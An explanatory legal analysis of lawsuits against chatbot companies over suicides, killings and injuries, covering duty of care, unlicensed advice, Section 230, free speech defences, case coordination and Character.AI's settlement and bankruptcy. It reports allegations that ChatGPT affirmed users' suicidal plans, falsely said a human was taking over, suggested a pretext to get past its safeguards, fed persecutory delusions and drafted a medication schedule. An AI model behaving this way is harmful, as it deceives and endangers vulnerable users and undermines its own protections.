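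| | Pastors in *Nally* | Treating psychiatrist | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to treat patients | No | Yes | No |
| Commercial service | No | Yes | Yes |
| Power to have someone admitted to hospital | No more than any citizen | Yes, within legal limits | No |
| Record of what the person said | Memory and perhaps notes | Clinical notes | Often every message |

A chatbot company differs from both the pastor and the psychiatrist. It has no licence and no custody of its users, but it runs a business, can keep a complete record of conversations and controls how its product replies. The court left open liability for unlicensed counsellors who "hold themselves out as professionals", a category that could include a companion persona that calls itself a therapist. ChatGPT fits less well, because OpenAI says it is no substitute for medical care.

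Justice Marcus Kaufman agreed that Nally's parents should lose but thought the pastors did owe him a duty. Several had testified that they could treat depression and even schizophrenia. Kaufman thought the duty required them to recognise the limits of their competence and tell a suicidal person to see a professional, which they had done. This would be a sensible duty to impose on chatbot companies, but it might not help the Raines. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed their son to help more than 100 times, which could satisfy a duty to refer.

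Plaintiffs therefore have a stronger case when they sue over harmful replies than over a failure to get help. The court in *Nally* was deciding whether counsellors must act to prevent a suicide, and the evidence did not show that the pastors had encouraged it. A plaintiff who wants chatbots to alert relatives is also asking for more than California requires of psychiatrists. In *Bellah v. Greenson*, a 1978 case discussed in *Nally*, an appeals court held that a psychiatrist need not tell an outpatient's parents that she is suicidal, but must still treat her with proper care.

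Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for "negligent undertaking", which could avoid the need to prove a special relationship. Someone who volunteers to protect another person must do so with care, even if they had no duty to help in the first place. Plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI took on such a task when it built software to detect users in danger. The company could object that this would punish it for monitoring users and reward competitors that don't. The usual limits on the claim partly answer that objection, because the plaintiff must generally show that careless protection increased the danger or that someone relied on it. Shamblin may have relied on such protection when ChatGPT falsely told him that a human was taking over.

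### Suits that allege unlicensed practice

Some plaintiffs argue that a chatbot gave advice that only a licensed professional may give. Sam Nelson's family makes this argument about advice on drug use. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive.

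The legal theory is usually negligence per se, under which a court presumes the defendant was careless if it broke a safety law meant to protect people like the injured person from that kind of injury. Lawyers used this theory in four of the eight cases they described when asking the court to group the California suits, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

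A company can reply that licensing laws regulate people who treat patients, and that ChatGPT only provides information, like a medical handbook. That comparison is reasonable when ChatGPT answers a general question about side effects, but much weaker when it writes a schedule based on one woman's prescription, as a doctor would.

Proving that the advice was unlicensed doesn't prove that it was bad. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralysed after treatment by an unlicensed practitioner, and New York's highest court held that the missing licence was not evidence of careless treatment. New York later changed that rule by statute, but the court's reasoning applies here. Licensing exists to protect patients from incompetent advice, so the epilepsy patient's parents should have to show that a competent doctor would not have recommended the schedule. Showing this would also establish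 most of an ordinary negligence claim.

### Assisting suicide and the conviction of Michelle Carter

Plaintiffs also use criminal law. In California it is a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage someone to commit suicide, and a civil plaintiff can rely on such a law even if prosecutors never charge anyone. The obstacle is proving intent. A language model can't commit a crime, so plaintiffs would have to show that people at the company wanted a user to die or at least intended to help the user commit suicide. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a claim under this law against the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record company, partly because they had not intended the death of the young man who had been listening to his songs.

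The Massachusetts case against Michelle Carter concerned recklessness, which is easier to prove than intent. Carter was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, died by suicide in July 2014. He was 18 and had a history of suicide attempts. They rarely met and mostly communicated by phone. At first she urged him to get treatment. In his last weeks she pressed him to go through with his plan and scolded him for delaying. During the attempt he became frightened and stopped, but she told him over the phone to continue and did not call for help. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter.

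In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld Carter's conviction. The trial judge had found that Carter's urging over nearly two weeks was reckless but did not cause Roy's death, because he was still making his own decisions. The judge found that she caused it only when she overcame his will after he had stopped his attempt. The appeal judges called causation in suicide cases "an incredibly complex inquiry".

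The decision supports plaintiffs on one important point, that words alone can legally cause a suicide. But by the same reasoning, months of gloomy conversation would count for less than the final exchange. Shamblin's case is probably the closest of those reported, since ChatGPT affirmed his intention for hours on his last night, but affirming a decision differs from ordering someone back after he has changed his mind. His parents would not have to meet the criminal standard of proof, and Massachusetts decisions don't bind California courts.

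Carter also knew what Roy was doing while she spoke to him, whereas no OpenAI employee appears to have been reading Shamblin's conversation. His parents would have to show that the people who released the model recklessly ignored the risk of such conversations in general, which is a different kind of recklessness from Carter's.

### Prior illness, terms of use and evasion

A user's earlier illness can support a company's argument that the harm would have happened anyway, but a company that knows a user is vulnerable may have to take more care. In a suit reported by Law360, a man with bipolar disorder says he told ChatGPT about his delusions. If he did, the company could not easily claim that it had no warning, although it may argue that it did not know what he wrote just because its software processed it.

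In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI also relied on its terms of use, under which users under 18 need a parent's permission, no one may use ChatGPT for self-harm or get around its safeguards, and users accept the service at their own risk. The terms help show what an adult user knew. They provide weaker protection against a child, who can usually cancel a contract in California. Companies there also can't use a contract to escape liability for gross negligence. A rule against self-harm is an unrealistic safeguard, because the risk of losing an account is unlikely to deter a suicidal person.

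An age limit is a better defence if the company enforces it. The company could hardly prevent a 15-year-old from passing a serious check with an adult's borrowed identity document. But if it only asks for a date of birth, it should expect many children to lie.

A user who disguises a dangerous question may get past even a reasonable filter, because no company can stop every trick. But the Raines allege that ChatGPT suggested the pretext their son used. If the logs show this, OpenAI can hardly blame him for following the suggestion. A pretext should also count for less if the user had already told the chatbot plainly that he wanted to die.

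In California, a user's own fault can reduce an award without defeating the claim. If a jury valued a family's loss at $10 million and assigned 60% of the fault to an adult user, the family would receive $4 million. In many states, courts refuse to treat a psychiatric patient's suicide as the patient's own fault when the hospital had a duty to prevent it. Whether chatbot users deserve the same protection depends on whether the company had a similar duty.

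### AB 316 and the defence that the AI acted alone

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Without the law, a company might have argued that nobody was responsible for a chatbot's harmful statement because no employee wrote or approved it.

Companies can still offer evidence about foreseeability, causation and other people's fault under AB 316, so they are not automatically liable. If an update unexpectedly makes a chatbot discourage users from seeing doctors, the company can't defend itself by saying that the model developed the behavior on its own, but it can argue that it tested the update thoroughly and had no way to find the problem. In a negligence case, the plaintiff would then have to show that better testing would have found it. Defendants may also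 argue that AB 316 doesn't apply to deaths before 2026, which include Raine's and Shamblin's.

### Killings and threats against other people

When a user attacks someone else, the victim may never have used the chatbot or agreed to its terms. The usual comparison is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows that a patient is likely to injure an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. The legislature later limited the duty to serious threats of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

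In the lawsuits over the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, OpenAI argues that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

A duty to report every suspicious user would be unworkable. Suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is planning an attack, and that software detects 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. The police would receive 1,080 correct reports a week and about 120,000 false ones. A duty that began only when an employee had read a serious threat against a named person would avoid most of those false reports and would be close to the duty therapists already have.

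*The killing of Suzanne Adams.* Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. The federal complaint, as quoted by The Answer San Diego, alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg that he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. ChatGPT also allegedly convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him.

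Neither estate has to rely on *Tarasoff*, since both allege that ChatGPT made Soelberg more dangerous, not merely that OpenAI failed to warn about him. OpenAI could reply that a deliberate killing is too far removed from anything it did. As in the radio contest, that defense depends on whether the company could foresee the violence. People with persecutory delusions occasionally attack the person they fear, so violence is a foreseeable result of telling such a user that his mother wants him dead. It is a much less foreseeable result of ordinary flattery. Adams's estate has the easier case in one respect, because she did nothing wrong. Her son's fault could reduce what OpenAI pays for her suffering and her family's loss, but in a negligence case the company might still have to pay all the financial losses.

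OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate because a similar case was pending in state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Federal courts may defer to a parallel state case only in exceptional circumstances, and Seeborg found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to the Daily Journal (2026). He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death is a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. He did not decide either question or whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

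In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, on the place, time and weapon (Fortune, 2026). Ikner has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026, arguing that ChatGPT should have had guardrails to alert someone that the police might need to investigate (PBS). A survivor filed another federal suit that August, claiming ChatGPT helped plan the attack (Sutton, 2026).

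OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It argues in a motion that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plan and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). OpenAI has separately raised a free-speech defence, and Joshi argues in response that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

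OpenAI's argument about knowledge is plausible for some of the messages. Ikner allegedly asked when the student union was busiest, which many students might ask. The argument would be much less plausible if he asked that in the same conversation as questions about a weapon and its effect on people. Even then, *Tarasoff* would help Joshi little, because Ikner isn't reported to have named a victim. In 1980 the California Supreme Court refused to hold a county liable for releasing a boy who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood and then killed one. Florida courts don't have to follow California, and one Florida appeals court declined to adopt *Tarasoff* in 1991. Joshi therefore seems better placed to argue that ChatGPT helped Ikner than that OpenAI should have called the police.

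The suit that most resembles *Tarasoff* was filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in April 2026 by an anonymous woman. She alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her, produced false clinical reports that he sent to her family and colleagues, and encouraged him to send her death threats. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), she also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged his account in August 2025 under the category "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it. A human reviewer allegedly restored it the next day, even though the chat logs contained the names of people he was targeting.

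If the allegations are true, an employee had access to the names of possible victims, unlike in the Florida case. OpenAI also restored the account itself, so the woman doesn't have to argue that it should have rescued her from a danger it had no part in. OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation, but the woman says she had already sent it a notice of abuse and that it took no action.

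On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn issued a temporary restraining order requiring OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May. Such an order prevents harm while the court considers the evidence, and does not establish that the company owed the woman a duty. It required little of OpenAI, since the account was already suspended. Kahn also told OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs by 17 April, which may matter more to the outcome. Her lawyers would be able to see what the reviewer could have read before restoring the account, and whether the man or ChatGPT first made the accusations against her.

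## Free speech and platform immunity as defences

A chatbot company could lose on defect, duty and causation and still win the case if federal law protects the chatbot's replies. Companies have invoked two protections. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power over speech, including a court's power to award damages for it. Section 230, a US law passed in 1996, shields online services from liability for content provided by others.

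### The First Amendment argument

Character Technologies used the First Amendment in its motion to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit. It cited failed suits that had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, and argued that "the medium makes no difference", Courthouse News reported. The argument has three premises:

1. A chatbot's replies are speech, or at least something that users have a right to receive.
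2. A court can't impose liability for speech unless the speech falls within a recognised exception.
3. No exception covers these replies.

If all three are true, most claims fail however badly the chatbot behaved. Calvert expects free speech protection to defeat most injury claims, including negligence claims, unless the plaintiff can meet the demanding test for incitement.

### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

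Judge Anne Conway considered the first premise in her May 2025 order in Garcia's case. She began by accepting that the company could rely on its users' rights. A party normally can't assert someone else's rights, but courts often let sellers do so when a restriction would stop their customers from buying. Conway compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a ban on sales to young men.

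Conway then asked whether the chatbot's replies were speech at all. The company had compared them to video game characters' dialogue and to conversations on social media, but she thought it hadn't explained how they were alike. She turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's 2024 opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about social media, which contrasted an algorithm that carries out a company's decision to exclude a certain message with an AI tool that determines which posts are hateful. Barrett questioned whether any human makes an expressive choice when the AI tool makes that judgment. Conway found Character.AI's output more like that of the AI tool and said she was "not prepared" to call it speech at that stage.

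Conway postponed deciding whether the First Amendment protects the output, but some commentators have read her order as a decision against the company. Tech Policy Press' *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) reports that she placed the output outside the First Amendment because it involved no intent to express a particular message. However, she agreed with the company that this intent test comes from cases about conduct, such as flag burning.

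In AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), First Amendment scholar Clay Calvert criticises Conway's reasoning. He points out that Barrett was discussing how platforms select and remove other people's posts, whereas Character.AI generates new words. Barrett was also concerned with a company's right to make editorial choices, while Conway had just accepted that the case depended on users' right to receive speech. Calvert prefers to rely on the Supreme Court's 2011 decision, which held that video games are speech because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters and dialogue. He argues that the user's part in the conversation doesn't change this, since readers of choose-your-own-adventure books also help determine the story.

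Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only sensible question for the judge was who was speaking. But he is uncomfortable with a defence based on the listener's rights when the listener was allegedly addicted to the chatbot and died.

Conway's caution has support in a brief that a University of Colorado law clinic filed before the ruling. According to TLPC, the clinic argued that language models produce text by statistical methods, without human intent, and that copyright law already denies protection to work no human created. The best defence of what Conway did is the clinic's further argument that a judge needs evidence about how the technology works before deciding the constitutional question.

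The copyright comparison is weak because copyright and free speech protect different things. The government can't forbid a newspaper to print the population of France, even though nobody can own that fact. The point about intent is stronger, but it mainly concerns the company's right to speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political propaganda from abroad without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights. A law that forbade chatbots to criticise the president would also restrict users' freedom, even though no human had written the criticism. Calvert therefore seems right that the First Amendment covers chatbot output in general.

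Free speech law can cover chatbot output in general without protecting every reply. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, makes this point in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, noting that some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. The other two premises determine how much protection a harmful reply gets.

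### Songs, stunts and a murder manual

The companies' best precedent on suicide is *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (1988), a California case over Ozzy Osbourne's music. John McCollum, a 19-year-old with serious emotional problems, died by suicide after listening to Osbourne's records for hours. His family alleged that the songs presented suicide as the only way out and addressed troubled young listeners directly as "you".

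The appeals court held that the First Amendment barred the suit. Speech loses protection as incitement only if the speaker intends it to produce imminent unlawful action and it is likely to do so. The court found no intent by Osbourne to cause listeners' imminent suicide, and no lyric that told anyone to do anything at a particular time. It added that reasonable people don't take lyrics literally, and that an artist may express the view that suicide is an acceptable answer to an unendurable life.

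Other courts have also rejected such claims when the person harmed was a child. The Volokh Conspiracy lists failed suits over a stunt on the *Mickey Mouse Club*, another on *The Tonight Show* and an article in *Hustler*, involving children aged 11, 13 and 14. In 1992 the US Supreme Court declined to review two rulings that protected Osbourne from similar claims in Georgia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pop/Rock* (1992). The refusal left those rulings in place but set no precedent.

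*McCollum* would help OpenAI defend a general discussion of Camus or Stoicism, like some of those Mathias Habib allegedly had. It would help less with Zane Shamblin's last night, when ChatGPT replied in plain prose to a man who had just stated his intention. Croskey also rejected the family's negligence claim, partly because Osbourne had recorded the music years earlier and had no live exchange with any listener. He contrasted this with the radio contest in *Weirum*, where the station had urged listeners on in real time. A chatbot conversation is a live exchange with one person, so that part of *McCollum* favours the plaintiffs. But they would still struggle to prove incitement, because they would need evidence that somebody at the company intended a user's death.

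The plaintiffs' best precedent is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*. In 1993 a hired killer followed a manual called *Hit Man* to murder three people in Maryland, and the victims' relatives sued its publisher for aiding and abetting. Hauprich, in *A Triple Homicide, a Book Publisher, and the First Amendment*, describes the question on appeal as whether free speech barred that claim. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that it did not, because detailed instructions can be assistance with a crime rather than advocacy of it.

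*Rice* therefore fits allegations that a chatbot supplied dangerous information, as in the case brought by Adam Raine's parents, better than allegations only that it romanticised death. However, the publisher in *Rice* had conceded for the purposes of the appeal that it intended to assist criminals and knew they would use the book. The judges suggested that a publisher who could merely have foreseen misuse might be protected. No chatbot company has made a comparable concession, and a general-purpose assistant has many lawful uses.

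Two criminal cases suggest a similar distinction. The Massachusetts court that upheld Michelle Carter's conviction also rejected her free speech defence, because the First Amendment doesn't protect words used to commit manslaughter. But in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), where the defendant had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged others to die, Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on advising or encouraging suicide while upholding the ban on assisting it. The court thought a ban on encouragement could reach people who only express an opinion about suicide. California's law also covers advice and encouragement, so a plaintiff who relies on it may face the same objection.

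### Liability for words outside these exceptions

The second premise is too broad if it means that every plaintiff must prove incitement or a crime. A patient can sue a doctor over careless advice, even though the advice is only words. Croskey's own list of unprotected speech includes misrepresentation and false advertising, which would cover some claims that a chatbot persona posed as a licensed therapist to attract users.

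A chatbot most resembles a doctor when it tailors advice to one person, as in the suit over an epilepsy patient's medication schedule. A judge could allow that claim without having to allow one against a health book's author, who gives every reader the same information.

Defamation is another established exception, and it has already produced rulings about chatbots. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the court found no negligence, partly because OpenAI had warned users extensively about false output, and that it treated Walters as a public figure, which made his claim harder to prove. In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss a similar suit against Google by the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to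 Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Neither suit concerned a physical or psychiatric injury, but if defamation law applies to chatbots, a company can't be immune merely because its product produces words.

### Who provided the content under Section 230

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". If someone posts a threat on Facebook, the victim can sue the person who posted it but generally not Meta. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* lists three conditions for this protection: the company must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the company as the publisher or speaker of the information, and someone else must have provided that information.

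ChatGPT probably meets the first condition, since it is an online service with many users, but the third condition is an obstacle. The law defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of" the information, a definition the court quoted in a case that *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* describes (Goldman, 2026). Partial responsibility is enough, so a company can't escape the definition just because the user's prompt influenced the reply.

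A company could argue that its model, much like a search engine, only recombines what other people wrote in response to what the user asks. But if a user asks whether he should die and the chatbot answers with approval, that approval comes from the model. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it doesn't cover AI output, as Elizabeth Nolan Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. His later opinion doesn't bind a court, but it matches the statute's text.

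The answer could still vary within a single conversation, because not all the words on the screen come from the model.

| Harmful words | Who provided them | Likely effect of Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| A reply the model composed | The company, at least in part | No protection |
| A passage the chatbot copied from a website | The website's author | Possible protection |
| Another user's description of a persona | That user | Protection for the description, but probably not for the model's replies in character |
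| A persona's reply that the user rewrote | The user | Protection for the rewritten words |

The last two rows matter mainly for Character.AI, where users create personas and, according to the company, Sewell Setzer rewrote some of the replies. The company could have invoked Section 230 for that material even if the defence failed for everything else.

The closest ruling on generated text concerns advertisements. In March 2026, a court refused Meta the protection of Section 230 in *Bouck v. Meta* because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the wording of fraudulent ads. In a second case that month, the plaintiffs focused on how Meta's algorithms had amplified ads, and Section 230 protected the company. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, notes that the Bouck plaintiffs lost even after overcoming the Section 230 defence, because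 federal securities law overrode their claims.

### Design features and the second condition

A plaintiff can also defeat Section 230 by showing that the claim doesn't treat the company as a publisher. The leading example is *Lemmon v. Snap*, which a federal appeals court in California decided in 2021. Three young men died in a car that had been travelling at more than 100 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. Their parents alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100, and that Snap knew this. The court let the suit proceed because the parents' claim rested on Snap's alleged duty to design a reasonably safe product and didn't depend on what anyone had posted.

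Social media cases are harder because a feature such as endless scrolling harms people while they look at other users' posts. Judge Carolyn Kuhl still allowed such claims in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025). Meta and Google had argued that a young woman known as K.G.M. was harmed by what she watched. Kuhl found enough evidence for a jury to decide that endless scrolling and autoplay had themselves contributed to the harm. She refused to extend immunity to every injury that would not have happened without other people's content. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts also rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in a suit over Instagram's design, according to Law360's *Mealey's Cyber Tech & E-Commerce* (2026).

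Chatbot plaintiffs need this argument less than K.G.M. did, because they can say that the company itself produced the words. But the First Amendment is a bigger obstacle for them. Kuhl rejected that defence too, reasoning that the features affected users "regardless of the nature of the third-party content viewed". A missing age check, or a reminder that draws a user back to the app, can also affect users regardless of what the chatbot says. This is harder to argue for sycophancy, because users encounter it only through the chatbot's words.

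Goldman rejects the distinction between an app's defects and its ideas because he regards design as part of a developer's expression. He also argued in 2025 that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring them. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with a large amount of sexual material harmful to minors. The decision would be more useful to a plaintiff who complained about sexual role-play with a child than to a plaintiff who wanted age checks for every kind of conversation.

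The two defences also conflict, because a company using Section 230 has to argue that somebody else provided the harmful words, while a company claiming its own First Amendment right to expression has to argue that the words are its own. Character Technologies avoided the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive the words, without saying who spoke them. Plaintiffs have the opposite difficulty, because arguing that the company created the reply defeats Section 230 but makes the reply look more like the company's speech.

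### What companies have pleaded and courts have decided

Character Technologies had not raised Section 230 in Garcia's case by October 2025, and a lawyer quoted by Fortune took this as a sign that companies doubted the defence would work. A month later, OpenAI raised it in its answer to the lawsuit by Raine's parents (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*). This is weak evidence that OpenAI expected the defence to work, because defendants routinely list every available defence in an answer to avoid losing the right to use it later.

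According to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, plaintiffs in the Florida State University litigation have tried to answer the platform immunity defence in advance by arguing that ChatGPT actively reasons and communicates with its users instead of passively storing other people's information. OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment there.

No court appears to have ruled on either defence in a chatbot injury case since Conway's order. Her case settled before she could revisit the speech question with evidence and before any appeals court reviewed her answer. In May 2026 National Law Review listed both defences among the issues that the coordinated California cases against OpenAI would have to address. An appeal from the Los Angeles social media verdict might produce guidance sooner. The Media Law Resource Center's *AI and Online Child Safety Dominate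 Agenda at San Francisco Digital Conference* reports that Goldman sees serious flaws in the pretrial rulings on both defences. If an appeals court agreed with him about the First Amendment, chatbot plaintiffs would lose much of the legal support for their design claims, even if Section 230 did not protect any chatbot replies.

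## How the claims are grouped, settled and brought by governments

No lawsuit over a chatbot injury appears to have reached a jury. By December 2026, one San Francisco judge was handling 33 of the suits against OpenAI, Character.AI had settled with several families and gone bankrupt, and nine states were suing OpenAI in their own courts.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

California judges can combine similar lawsuits from several counties in a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP). Each plaintiff keeps a separate case with its own facts and damages, unlike in a class action, where a few people sue on behalf of a larger group. The plaintiffs share much of the work before trial, and one judge rules on the legal questions their cases have in common.

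Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California approved the coordination of 12 suits as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431) on 3 February 2026. Two legal groups filed seven of them together in November 2025, on behalf of Allan Brooks, Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and the families of Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. The others are the Raines' suit, one by First County Bank for the estate of Suzanne Adams, and three newer cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13 suits, perhaps because the lawyers had also listed one by Taylor Rose Knowlton. Murphy left that suit out because he had no evidence that the lawyers had given proper notice of it.

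The seven November plaintiffs asked for coordination, arguing that the cases concerned the same model, GPT-4o, and harms that arose in or after April 2025. They expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Questioning the same 20 employees separately in 33 cases would take 660 sessions instead of 20. The plaintiffs also wanted to avoid contradictory rulings and pointed out that settlements of large numbers of injury claims almost always follow some kind of grouping.

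OpenAI supported the request. It stood to save the same costs, and Murphy's order froze the cases until a new judge took over, which gave OpenAI the pause it had already asked for. Grouping also prevents the plaintiff with the strongest case from going to trial before the others.

The Raines and First County Bank opposed coordination. They probably feared delay, though Murphy's order doesn't give their reasons. The Raines had sued ten weeks before the November plaintiffs, and OpenAI had already answered their complaint. They also stood to lose some control over their own case. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman, who now runs the proceeding, appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He said he would restructure the team if its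 members didn't cooperate. Such a team usually chooses the arguments for the whole group, so a family may have to accept a strategy its own lawyer would not have chosen.

By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News. The newer cases have less in common with the first twelve. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the proceeding as litigation over GPT-4o, but Mathias Habib's conversations took place months after GPT-5 had become the default model. An expert's findings about GPT-4o's sycophancy could therefore help Shamblin's parents without helping Habib's. Courts can still coordinate cases with such differences. In *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court*, a 1992 decision that the plaintiffs cited, an appeals court overruled a judge who had refused to coordinate 600 breast implant cases because the implants, makers and injuries differed. The judge in charge can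 separate an unusual case later.

Schulman does not appear to have chosen test cases or set a trial date. A trial is probably years away, judging by the social media litigation. Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled on the first challenges there in October 2023, and the first trial began in January 2026. If Schulman rules on OpenAI's challenges in early 2027 and the cases then move at the same speed, the first trial would start in 2029.

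Some important cases will stay outside the group because a California state proceeding can't include suits in federal court. These include the suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate and seven filed in April 2026 by families of people killed or injured at Tumbler Ridge. The Tumbler Ridge suits allege that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not report it to the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). The suits over Google's Gemini, including those filed in November 2026, are also separate because JCCP 5431 concerns ChatGPT.

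OpenAI tried to stop this kind of duplication in the Soelberg case. Judge Richard Seeborg refused and wrote that the defendants "repeatedly misstate the law" on when a federal court must defer to a state one, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports. Two judges in San Francisco may therefore answer the same question differently, such as whether ChatGPT is a product. If they disagree about California law, only the California Supreme Court could settle the question.

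### The Character.AI settlement

Unlike OpenAI, Character.AI settled with Megan Garcia and other families before any trial. Moen traces most of the sequence of events through court dockets.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January | The parties in Garcia's case announce a settlement in principle |
| July | A California probate court approves a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants" |
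| 11 October | A referee approves the individual settlements |
| 12 October | Character Technologies files for bankruptcy |
| 14 October | A group of states files a notice in the bankruptcy case |
| 15 October | Garcia drops her case for good |
| 21 October | A Texas court dismisses a suit by two parents |

In a settlement in principle, the parties have agreed on the main terms but haven't finalized the deal. Here they still needed court approval, which many states require when an adult settles on behalf of a child or a dead person's estate. The judge checks that the adult hasn't accepted a bad offer or kept money that belongs to someone else. Garcia then dismissed her suit "with prejudice", which means she can't bring the same claims again.

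The settlement's terms are secret, so other families can't use them to estimate what their own claims are worth, and outsiders can't tell how much Character Technologies paid or whether Google, a co-defendant, paid most of it. The settlement also left undecided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell Setzer's death and whether its replies were protected speech.

The other families' suits that ended in October left similar questions unresolved. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have held any chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

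### What bankruptcy does to people with claims

Character Technologies filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. People who say its chatbots injured them must instead submit a claim in the bankruptcy by a deadline. They can still ask for a trial in an ordinary federal court to decide what the company owes them, but winning doesn't guarantee full payment.

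In a bankruptcy, lenders with collateral get their money first, followed by the lawyers and others who run the process. Injured people usually share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. If the sale of a company raises $60 million and the lenders and lawyers take $40 million, $20 million is left. Creditors with $200 million in claims would then get 10% of what they are owed, so a family with a $5 million claim would get $500,000. Insurance could add to that if the company had a policy that covered the injury.

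The families who had already settled may be in a better position. If Google or an insurer agreed to pay them, the bankruptcy should make little difference. If Character Technologies still owed them money on 12 October, they would be creditors like everyone else. Garcia and others permanently gave up their suits after the filing, which they probably would not have done unless they had been paid or had another secure source of payment.

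When a company goes bankrupt, people who haven't sued yet face the greatest difficulty. Bankruptcy courts can let a buyer take the company's assets free of most older claims. Parents who first open their daughter's chat logs in 2028 might find that the new owner isn't liable and the old company has no money left. Courts sometimes make exceptions for people who had no notice of the bankruptcy. The filing also doesn't normally protect other defendants, so the parents could still try to sue Google or Character.AI's founders.

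### Litigation or computing costs

The families' lawsuits probably contributed to Character.AI's bankruptcy, but there is little public evidence of how much. The company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). These could include settlements and lawyers' fees, but also almost any other problem that made the business unprofitable.

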